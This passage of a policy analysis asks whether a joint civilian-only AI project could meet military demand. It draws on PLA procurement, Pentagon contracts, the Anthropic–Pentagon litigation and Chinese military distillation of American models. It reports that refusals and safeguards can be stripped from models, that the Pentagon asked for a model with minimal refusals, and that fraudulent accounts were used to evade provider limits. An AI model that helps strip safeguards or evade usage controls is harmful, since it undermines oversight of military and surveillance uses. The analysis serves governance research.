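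Procurement records are more direct evidence of what the PLA does. Probasco and her colleagues at CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests included tools to predict social unrest and political tension from news and social media, to detect American ships and submarines, to counter space-based systems, and to make and spot deepfakes. One sought a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Most budgets were small and most deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests experimentation rather than mass production. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded over the same two years.

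These records are harder to dismiss as rhetoric than a five-year plan, but they have gaps. They omit classified work, and the requests include no major weapons systems. CSET did not count the requests by purpose, so they don't show whether the PLA wants targeting tools more than cyber tools. The originals are no longer online, and CSET withholds references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so the records are hard for outsiders to check. China also publishes no AI budget comparable to the American one.

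The PLA values AI that helps commanders make decisions partly because it considers its own officers weak, so its interest is not only a reaction to the United States. A joint project that reassured Beijing about American intentions would not address the PLA's concern about its officers.

Some of the demand for military AI comes from outside the contest between the United States and China. Probasco and colleagues cite three systems that support military decisions: Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which help pick targets, and Ukraine's Delta, which gathers battlefield information into a shared picture. Both countries have used these systems in wars against enemies that do not lead in AI. An agreement among the leading AI powers would not have made the systems less useful to them.

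### Which wants a peaceful project could meet

The American strategy and budget and the Chinese requests overlap a great deal:

| Want | American examples | Chinese examples |
|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | Agents for battle management | Forecasts of world events, planning aids for commanders |
| Targeting | AI in the kill chain | Finding ships and submarines |
| Cyber operations | A share of the money for lead projects | Tools for attack and defense |
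| Autonomous weapons | Drone Dominance | Control of many aircraft at once |
| Weapons design | Open Arsenal | Little evidence, because CSET left engineering requests for later work |

A peaceful project could build most of the technology for **faster decisions**. A model that reads ten thousand reports and proposes a plan can organize flood relief or an invasion. The charter would have to define where peaceful use stops, including whether an army may use the project's model to run its payroll. But commanders want to decide faster than the enemy, and an assistant the enemy also has would not help them do that.

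**Targeting** is harder to share because it depends on secret sensor data and combat records, which no state would hand to a rival's engineers. Hegseth lists data from two decades of American operations among the advantages that no other military can copy. The project could still unintentionally help with targeting, because software that detects illegal fishing boats from space needs only modest changes to detect warships.

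In **cyber operations**, a peaceful project could directly satisfy part of the military demand by finding and repairing flaws in software that everyone uses. Each repair would protect all the members at once and leave attackers with one fewer way in. In the terms of the worked example, this lowers w, the return on a unit of military effort. The repairs would not protect secret military networks that the project never sees, and armed forces would still want to break into each other's networks. Until the flaws are fixed, the project's list of them would also be very useful for attacks, so members' intelligence services would want to read it early.

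The charter would bar autonomous weapons outright, so members would have to develop them outside the project. Much of this work would also not be covered by an exclusive project's ban on large training runs, because a small drone has to steer itself using models small enough to run on the chips it carries.

Weapons design may be the largest spillover from a peaceful project. A model that can invent better batteries, alloys and control systems for civilian use has most of the skills needed to design a missile, even though nobody in the project would ask it to. A member state would only need a copy of the model, or enough access to it, to apply those skills. The project could train the model to refuse, but a government with time and good engineers might get around the refusals.

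### Would the American government build frontier AI itself?

Hegseth's strategy relies on companies to make the models. A joint project would face a different competitor if the US government decided to build its own models. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study from about May 2025, gives rough odds of that.

The researchers held a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy, using the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Participants made private estimates, saw each other's figures and reasons, looked at data on 35 past American innovations, debated, and then estimated again without having to agree. The researchers asked them to imagine that an AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. The project that built it counted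 as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

The participants' median probabilities for a government-led project averaged 34%, with experts at 40% and forecasters at 28%. The most likely form was a consortium of several laboratories, at 14%, followed by a single contractor at 9%. Participants put the chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project at 46%. Multiplying 34% by 46% gives about a 16% chance that the first system would be under military or intelligence control.

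That 16% excludes cases where a government simply buys a finished model, so it is a poor guide to whether the military would have such a system. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, the armed forces could have the model within a month of its release without having led its development.

The estimates are also very uncertain. The average 90% interval around the 34% ran from 11% to 61%, and the discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The workshop took place before the January strategy, and nobody has shown that the method works well for ten-year forecasts of this kind. When the researchers later sorted their historical cases, a simple average suggested a 77% chance of military or intelligence control, well above the participants' 46%. That could mean the participants' estimate was too low, or that older projects such as the atomic bomb are a poor guide to AI.

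The participants' reasons may be more useful than their numbers. Four argued that the government would build such a system mainly for national security, so a security agency would be the natural choice to run it. One thought military control could shut out foreign nationals, a serious loss given how many work in the leading laboratories. A joint project needs foreign engineers by definition, so it could hardly run under the Pentagon. Another participant expected the first system to be civilian and the Defense Department to control a later version adapted for military use. A peaceful-use clause would have to prevent that second step.

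## Contracts and court records: the control militaries demand over AI models

American AI companies have already moved from civilian models to military versions, largely by choice. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban on weapons and surveillance in 2025, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). These bans resembled a peaceful-use clause, except that each company could repeal its own at any time. A joint project's clause would be harder to repeal because several governments would have to agree.

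The business grew quickly after the bans ended. In November 2024, Fortune (2024) described most military work with generative AI as small projects and tests. By July 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion that the Defense Department had earmarked for nine AI firms in one fiscal year. That figure covers all the firms' work for the department, so it overstates spending on frontier models.

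### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it blacked out. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Military advantage is thus a stated purpose of the contracts, and a joint project cannot give it to all its members at once.

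The Pentagon bought the companies' cooperation as well as access to their software. It could give them test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would brief officers on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and Google would also report on how America's adversaries use AI. Engineers from all four companies would join the military in simulated crises. The Pentagon hoped this exchange would lead to "iterative refinement" of frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

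The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She would rather the public relied on independent assessments.

OpenAI went further in February 2026, when it agreed to place engineers inside the military, including at the commands that run American operations abroad. A joint project among rivals could not offer anything like this, because its staff would include citizens of the countries the Pentagon plans to fight, and no general would brief them on those plans. Even if a defense ministry obtained the project's model weights, it would want its own engineers to adapt the model to secret work.

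The most disputed passage in the papers, from one version of OpenAI's contract, asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Developers train their models to refuse some requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a government lawyer confirmed this was the final, signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said the passage came from a draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the department had agreed to remove it. The Intercept, which published the article, has a conflict of interest because it is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI's own account is enough to show that the Pentagon asked for the wording.

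### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence of how much control a defense ministry wants, because both sides lost a great deal by holding their positions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic supplied the military with a special version of its Claude model under looser rules than ordinary customers get. The military could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. The Pentagon accepted these two limits for some time. While both were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and the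 July 2025 contract.

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for its staff. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy required an "any lawful use" term in all the department's AI contracts.

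Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based his case mainly on how the models behave. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. The company added that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei accepted that military decisions belonged to the department and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

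Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it is easy to see why the Pentagon objected, since few commanders would want to ask a company for permission during combat. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage rules.

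Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a danger to national security or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. These threats are hard to reconcile. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. OpenAI reportedly completed a deal for classified networks the same day. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone spy on or sabotage government systems. Michael was still exchanging draft contracts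 with Amodei, and on 4 March he wrote that "we are very close here".

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, had given it no fair chance to respond, and had stretched a law that Congress wrote with hostile foreign powers in mind. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. Her ruling addressed only the punishment, so the Pentagon could still insist on "any lawful use" and buy elsewhere.

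The federal appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to "a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that every other company's model is a black box too. In June the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and kept it, according to Miller (2026), *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

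The appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

The judges disagreed mainly over whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The law covers suppliers who might "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its operation. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so Anthropic's reasons for setting its limits did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce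 limits that the department finds unreasonable becomes a risk. These passages come from *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

The majority's reading could cause trouble for a joint project. Suppose the project licensed its model to the Pentagon for payroll and medical records but kept the right to withdraw it from anything military. However friendly the other members were, an American defense secretary could plausibly call that a supply-chain risk, because the project would be openly willing to withhold functions the Pentagon might consider necessary.

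On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. The Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its work in the meantime.

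### Sovereign control in practice

The Pentagon would not accept a supplier's veto even when it existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits. Once Claude is running on a military system, the company cannot see what officers ask, change the model or switch it off, and the government eventually stopped disputing this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The model also does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before it is used in operations.

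Katsas nevertheless had a point about new versions. He thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Testing might catch this, but the military would still have to reject the new model and keep the old one. A copy of the weights protects a state from losing the model it already has, but not from falling behind if the supplier's next model is unsuitable.

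The Pentagon has responded by using several suppliers. According to DW, in May 2026 it reached agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection to put their AI on classified networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle and reports that the agreed purpose was "lawful operational use". A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some of these agreements were not yet formal contracts.

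Michael told reporters that by September the military had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading developer changes every month, or perhaps every week. He also said users of Maven, the military's main system for battlefield data, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Michael had a strong incentive to say the switch had gone well, but its speed is impressive and suggests that no single company's refusal can deprive the Pentagon of frontier AI while the company's competitors are willing to sell.

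An exclusive project with a peaceful-use clause would end that competition and leave the military with no supplier of new frontier models. For Michael, this would be worse than the arrangement he had just escaped, in which the military's only supplier objected to two uses.

Armed forces also want to run models on closed networks, so that neither the supplier nor an enemy can watch them, but this can make the models less useful. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect the model to an inbox. Those restrictions come from the military's own systems and have little to do with which company made the model. The Pentagon tolerates them for the sake of security, at least for now, which is some evidence that it values control highly.

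There is less evidence on modification. The request for minimal refusals shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that behaved differently from the public one, but it was asking OpenAI to make the changes. It has also signed up Reflection, which makes open-source models that customers can alter themselves. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, questions whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to check the performance of many of its suppliers' proprietary systems. So the Pentagon has been much more successful at removing suppliers' vetoes than at gaining full sovereign control.

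It has also made exceptions when it badly wanted a particular model. The Intercept cites a March Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. The six-month phase-out may explain this, since a military at war cannot easily change software in a week.

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, a month after the designation, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin cites news reports from about that time that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, is part of the department that had just called Anthropic a security risk. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that other agencies also wanted Mythos in June but could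 get no clear guidance from the White House. The reports about the NSA do not establish how widely it used the model or on what terms. If they are right, part of the American military was willing to overlook the department's objections to a supplier to get an unusually capable model.

### Buyers outside the United States

The American record is unusually full because lawsuits made it public. In Europe, the clearest evidence of the control militaries want is in what governments buy. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral, the leading French AI developer, to run the company's models on infrastructure under French control. Germany and Britain have been more willing to buy from American companies. In 2025, the German military's IT company ordered a version of Google's cloud that runs without an internet connection, and Britain's defence ministry announced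 a partnership with Palantir on AI for planning and targeting.

These purchases suggest that European defense ministries differ over how much foreign dependence they will tolerate. The French ministry wants a domestic supplier, while the German and British ministries will use an ally's company for at least some work. Some ministries would therefore not reject a project just because it was partly under foreign control. The ban on military use would be a bigger obstacle. The purchases do not show whether the three governments would have accepted limits like Anthropic's.

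European law offers a closer parallel to a civilian joint project. The European Union's AI Act sets common rules for its member states but excludes defense entirely, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The members kept military AI out of these rules even though most of them are military allies and they already share a court and a parliament. States that distrust each other would probably insist on at least as much freedom over military AI.

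### Would a defense ministry rely on a joint project?

A ministry that rejected two limits from a domestic company seems very unlikely to rely on a project that foreign governments help run and that bars all military use. However, the Anthropic case is imperfect evidence for this.

If Lin is right that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, the designation may reflect the Trump administration's temper more than military needs. The demand for "all lawful uses" is better evidence of those needs, because the Pentagon made it months before the dispute became public and then extended it to every AI supplier.

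The Pentagon may also be more flexible than Hegseth sounds. It accepted Anthropic's two limits until late 2025, and OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Another contractor said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations (Altoona Mirror, 2026). Amodei dismissed the OpenAI arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked memo. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, because the government blacked out the whole section on oversight in the copy The Intercept received. OpenAI's limits might bind the military or only repeat what the law already requires. In either case, a different defense secretary could accept more limits.

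The best objection to the inference is that these complaints are about companies setting the limits. Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" were trying to control the armed forces. After a ruling in the government's favor, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted by MeriTalk. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), also objects to a vendor reserving control over lawful military uses. None of these arguments applies to a treaty that the president signs and the Senate approves. In the United States such a treaty becomes law, so a use that it clearly banned would no longer be a "lawful use". The Pentagon's rule is therefore compatible in principle with a peaceful-use clause.

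Unlike a company's terms of service, a treaty can also bind a country's rivals. Anthropic's limits restrained only the American military, and China would have given up nothing in return. A government might accept a much stricter limit if its rivals accepted it too and it could verify their compliance. But members of a non-exclusive project could still get military models elsewhere, so a peaceful-use clause alone would give their rivals little reason to disarm.

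Supporters of a joint project can reply that it was never meant to supply armies. It could develop medicines, do safety research and support public services while defense ministries continued to buy from companies. This is a reasonable division of labor, and nothing in the contracts or court records suggests that it would fail. But each member would still have a separate defense program, and several frontier developers already work for the American one.

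Defense ministries could ignore the joint project if it fell behind the companies. If it pulled far ahead, as its backers hope, the ministries would be using inferior models while a project that their own governments helped pay for had the best one in the world. The reports about Mythos suggest that at least one intelligence agency would then ask for access.

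## Records of diversion: can civilian-only limits on AI models be enforced?

A peaceful-use clause is only worth having if armies cannot easily get around it. No joint project has tried to enforce one on a frontier model. But companies have tried to stop particular armies from using their models, and Chinese military researchers have published accounts of using those models anyway. Most of the evidence concerns China, partly because Chinese leaders have spent decades moving civilian technology into their armed forces, and partly because American officials and researchers have investigated China the most.

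### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement. It grew out of a 1978 policy of Deng Xiaoping's that mostly encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, as CSET recounts, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. In 2017 the Communist Party created a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission with Xi as its first director. The provinces then set up their own commissions, with offices to do the daily work.

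American officials described military-civil fusion as a legal duty. Mike Pence, then vice president, said in 2019 that companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military". If that were strictly true, a joint project with Chinese members could not keep any of its technology from the PLA.

Researchers have been more doubtful. In Defense One (2021), analysts from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. But they thought that decades of attempts to draw private companies into defense work had achieved "at best, limited success". However, Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a congressional commission that fusion might have an especially large effect in new areas such as AI, robotics and space.

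The PLA's contracts give some support to both views. CSET looked closely at the 338 organizations that won at least two AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024:

| | State-owned companies | Companies reporting no state ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of contracts | $242.9 million | $100.8 million |
| Average contract | $747,340 | $170,048 |
| Share of known bids that won | 63% | 61% |

The companies in the right-hand column won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, and two thirds of these companies were founded since 2010. iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition firm, was among the most frequent winners, with 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. Universities and institutes outside the traditional defense group won 224 contracts. The PLA therefore now buys AI from a wide range of civilian suppliers, though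 it still gives the big contracts to its traditional suppliers. The success rates are less informative than they look, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bidders and some of the apparently private firms probably have undisclosed state ties.

Almost 3,800 organizations bid for this work. Suppliers can get subsidies and a chance at more profitable contracts later, so they appear to bid more for commercial reasons than because the state forces them to. CSET could not tell whether the fusion policy explains their participation. For a joint project, the reason may not matter much. Engineers, including American ones, could take useful techniques they learned there home to companies that sell to the armed forces, whether those companies do so because of a law or a good contract.

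Xi seems to have stopped using the term "military-civil fusion" in public after 2019, and the five-year plans of 2021 and 2026 leave it out. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an article in The Diplomat, argues that Beijing dropped the term because it had provoked American sanctions, but kept the policy. The Party's charter still lists it, and the commission in Shandong province was still operating in 2025. In Qingdao, a joint laboratory set up by a civilian laboratory and the navy's submarine academy had "military-civil fusion" in its name. It changed the name but kept working on undersea warfare. This is good evidence that the institutions survived, though it doesn't show how much technology passes through them. It also suggests that inspectors would learn little from a laboratory's name or official purpose.

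### American models in Chinese military research

Meta's Llama is the clearest example of a use limit that failed. Meta published the weights under a licence that forbade military use, but it had no way to take them back once they were public. In a June 2024 paper, six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, described adapting one of the smaller models, Llama-13B, into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Reuters found the paper, and Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) and The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* relay its findings.

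In November 2024, the same month the story came out, Meta changed its policy to give US government agencies access to its models. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes this and adds that the US Defense Department has also explored military uses of such models with American companies. Since then the Pentagon has signed up most of the leading American developers, so civilian models are moving into armies outside China too.

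A company can protect a model better by keeping the weights on its own servers and showing customers only the answers. Someone can still train another model on those answers, which is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and the dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers linked to the PLA widely use distillation (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Researchers from PLA Unit 96941, for example, wanted AI to summarize software code but thought a foreign company's model unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code, then used those summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside Chinese military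 networks. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), which supplied much of the material for the Reuters review, reports that the researchers found no significant difference between the domestic model's summaries and GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or concision.

The unit, much like the Pentagon, wanted a capable model on a closed network without the supplier monitoring its use. It got one, but only for a single narrow task. Outsiders are not sure what the unit does. Reuters calls it an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, because that service's unit numbers begin with 96.

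Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that sorts social media posts, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Other papers describe shrinking an image model so that a drone can navigate and help pick targets when its communications are cut, and running a target-recognition model on battlefield hardware in simulated naval operations. Reuters does not say that the original models in those two cases were American, so the papers show that the PLA finds distillation useful, but not that it got around a limit.

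All of these papers describe attempts, and researchers who have good reason to publish a working prototype have little reason to mention that no unit adopted it. The American models were also modest. GPT-3.5 was old when the paper on it appeared, and Haiku was the smallest Claude model of its generation. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that Trevor Koverko, co-founder of an AI data company, told Reuters that distillation transfers "selected capabilities" and does not make anyone independent of frontier AI.

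The papers could also understate the problem. Cheung points out that Chinese journals take one or two years to publish, so the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and the most sensitive work probably never appears. He still calls the role of distillation in Chinese AI "not decisive".

Both sides have an interest in how outsiders read this evidence. Just Security, an American law and policy site, calls for government action, partly to keep extracted capabilities out of Chinese military systems. Beijing accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism" and says American companies do similar things. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially its open models. The Chinese objections concern whether distillation is wrong and how much Chinese developers have gained from it, but they cast little doubt on the military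 papers, which describe their own methods.

### Chinese models on military networks

The PLA no longer needs American models for many purposes, because good Chinese ones are free to download. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on these models. It cites PLA purchasing notices, several of which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes:

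| Date of notice | Models | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A model to run and adapt on a military office network |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, MiniMax | Software and AI agents, on a network with no internet connection |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
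| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber training range supporting "intelligent attack" |

In two purchasing notices eight days apart, the PLA sought the same model family, once to help army doctors and once to help simulated attackers. If a charter allowed the doctors' use, inspectors would have to make sure that the copy in the hospital stayed there. The notices show only what the buyer wanted. The committees did not identify any live operation that used the models, and there is no sign that the PLA broke a rule by asking for them.

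IANS also reports that people associated with a cyber-intelligence bureau of the PLA had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. American companies have agreed to brief the Pentagon, so such contact would not be unusual.

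American businesses use these models too. Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States for customer support. Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer or made an agreement with one. So the developer of a downloaded model may have no relationship with its users, including military ones.

### What an inspector could count

The usual model for policing peaceful use is the nuclear one. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work rather like auditors. They take the nuclear material a plant had at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure at the end:

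missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors compare the amount missing with a set quantity, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 109.8 kg, the missing 0.2 kg is probably measurement error. If they measure 101 kg, the missing 9 kg would be more than a bomb's worth.

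Measurement error limits this method. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten times the set quantity, so inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and surprise visits. But diverting nuclear material at least reduces the amount left at the plant.

Copying a model's weights leaves no shortfall for an audit to find. If an employee copies them on Tuesday, an audit on Wednesday will find exactly what an audit on Monday would have found. Llama-13B has about 13 billion weights, and at two bytes each they take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Frontier models are much bigger, but they are still only files. There is also no model size equivalent to the 8 kg threshold, because a small model that recognizes ships could matter more to a navy than a huge one that writes essays.

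Counting chips could help inspectors enforce an exclusive project's ban on outside training runs, but adapting a finished model takes little computing power. The House committees' report says anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

An inspector who found the model on a military computer would still have to work out what it was being used for. The same model writes civilian and military code, and sometimes the code is the same. Software that steers a drone between trees could help a forester count pines or a soldier reach a trench. The only evidence of purpose may be in the user's questions, files and plans, which a defense ministry would be very unlikely to show to a rival's inspectors.

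### Legal exemptions

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and to an army has to follow the Act for the hospitals' use but not for the army's. European regulators who found a civilian model in a targeting system therefore could not punish that use under the Act.

Nuclear safeguards have a narrower exemption. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from making nuclear explosives, but does not bar them from putting reactors in submarines. The standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a state withdraw material from inspection for a non-explosive military use. The state has to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency, promise not to make a bomb with the material, and keep the agency informed of the amount. Inspections resume when the material returns to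 peaceful use. The agency does not approve the military activity or see classified information about it. Brazil and Australia have opened talks with the agency about using this provision for submarines.

If states insisted on these exemptions for reactors and for AI regulation, they would probably ask for one in a joint project's charter too. An obvious version would let members take the model for defensive cyber work. That would be much riskier than letting them withdraw uranium, because inspectors can weigh the uranium when it comes back, but nobody can prove that a state has deleted every copy of the model.

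The project could also borrow a nuclear rule that bars a state from using the exemption if it has separately promised a supplier that the material will serve only peaceful purposes. A charter could attach a similar promise to the model, which would override any military exemptions members had under other laws. This would close the legal gap, but members would still need a way to detect a breach.

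### Three ways to give members the model

How well the clause could work depends heavily on how members can use the models they have built. The project could publish the weights, keep them on its servers and answer requests, or allow use only inside its own buildings.

If the project **released its weights**, the peaceful-use clause would become a licence like Meta's. The project might hear of military use if an army published a paper or a purchasing notice, but it could not search for such use systematically. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, a website where developers share their work. People can also rename a model and build it into other products, which makes it hard to trace. Users can easily remove a model's refusals, and leaving dangerous material out of the training data would also weaken the model for doctors and engineers.

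Releasing the weights would cost the members almost nothing and give each of them sovereign control. Rivals would all receive the same model, though those with better data and more chips would get more out of it. Brundage's plan to share distilled versions around the world could easily have the same result if the recipients got the weights.

**Hosted access** gives the project much more information, because every request passes through its servers. The project can check who the users are, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Anthropic's experience shows that these measures can work, but sometimes late. According to ChinaTechNews, the company accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of holding more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would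 be unremarkable for a busy office worker, so the scale of the operation was visible only across many accounts together.

A joint project would find civilian-only limits harder to enforce than Anthropic does. Anthropic does not serve China, so an account run from there breaks its rules whatever the user asks. The project's members would all be entitled to use the model, so a monitor would have to tell a member's software companies from its cyber forces. Such a monitor would probably have missed Unit 96941, which asked for summaries of code, as programmers do every day. The military work began after the answers had left OpenAI's servers. Strict limits on the number of answers would slow distillation, but they would also hurt the schools and businesses the project was supposed to serve.

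Members would also lose some privacy. If a French drug company asked about a molecule it had not yet patented, the project's reviewers, some of them perhaps American or Chinese, might be able to read the question. Automated monitors could handle most requests, but a person would have to look at the doubtful ones. Members would also depend on the project to keep answering their requests, a kind of dependence the Pentagon refused to accept with Anthropic.

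**Use only inside shared facilities** is the strictest arrangement. Researchers would bring their problems to the project's buildings, the weights would never leave, and staff from several member states would review the results before anyone took them home. This could prevent most large-scale distillation and would make the weights difficult to copy, because a thief would have to get past colleagues from rival countries. However, researchers would still remember what they had learned, and a reviewer who approved a better battery could not know whether it would end up in a car or a torpedo.

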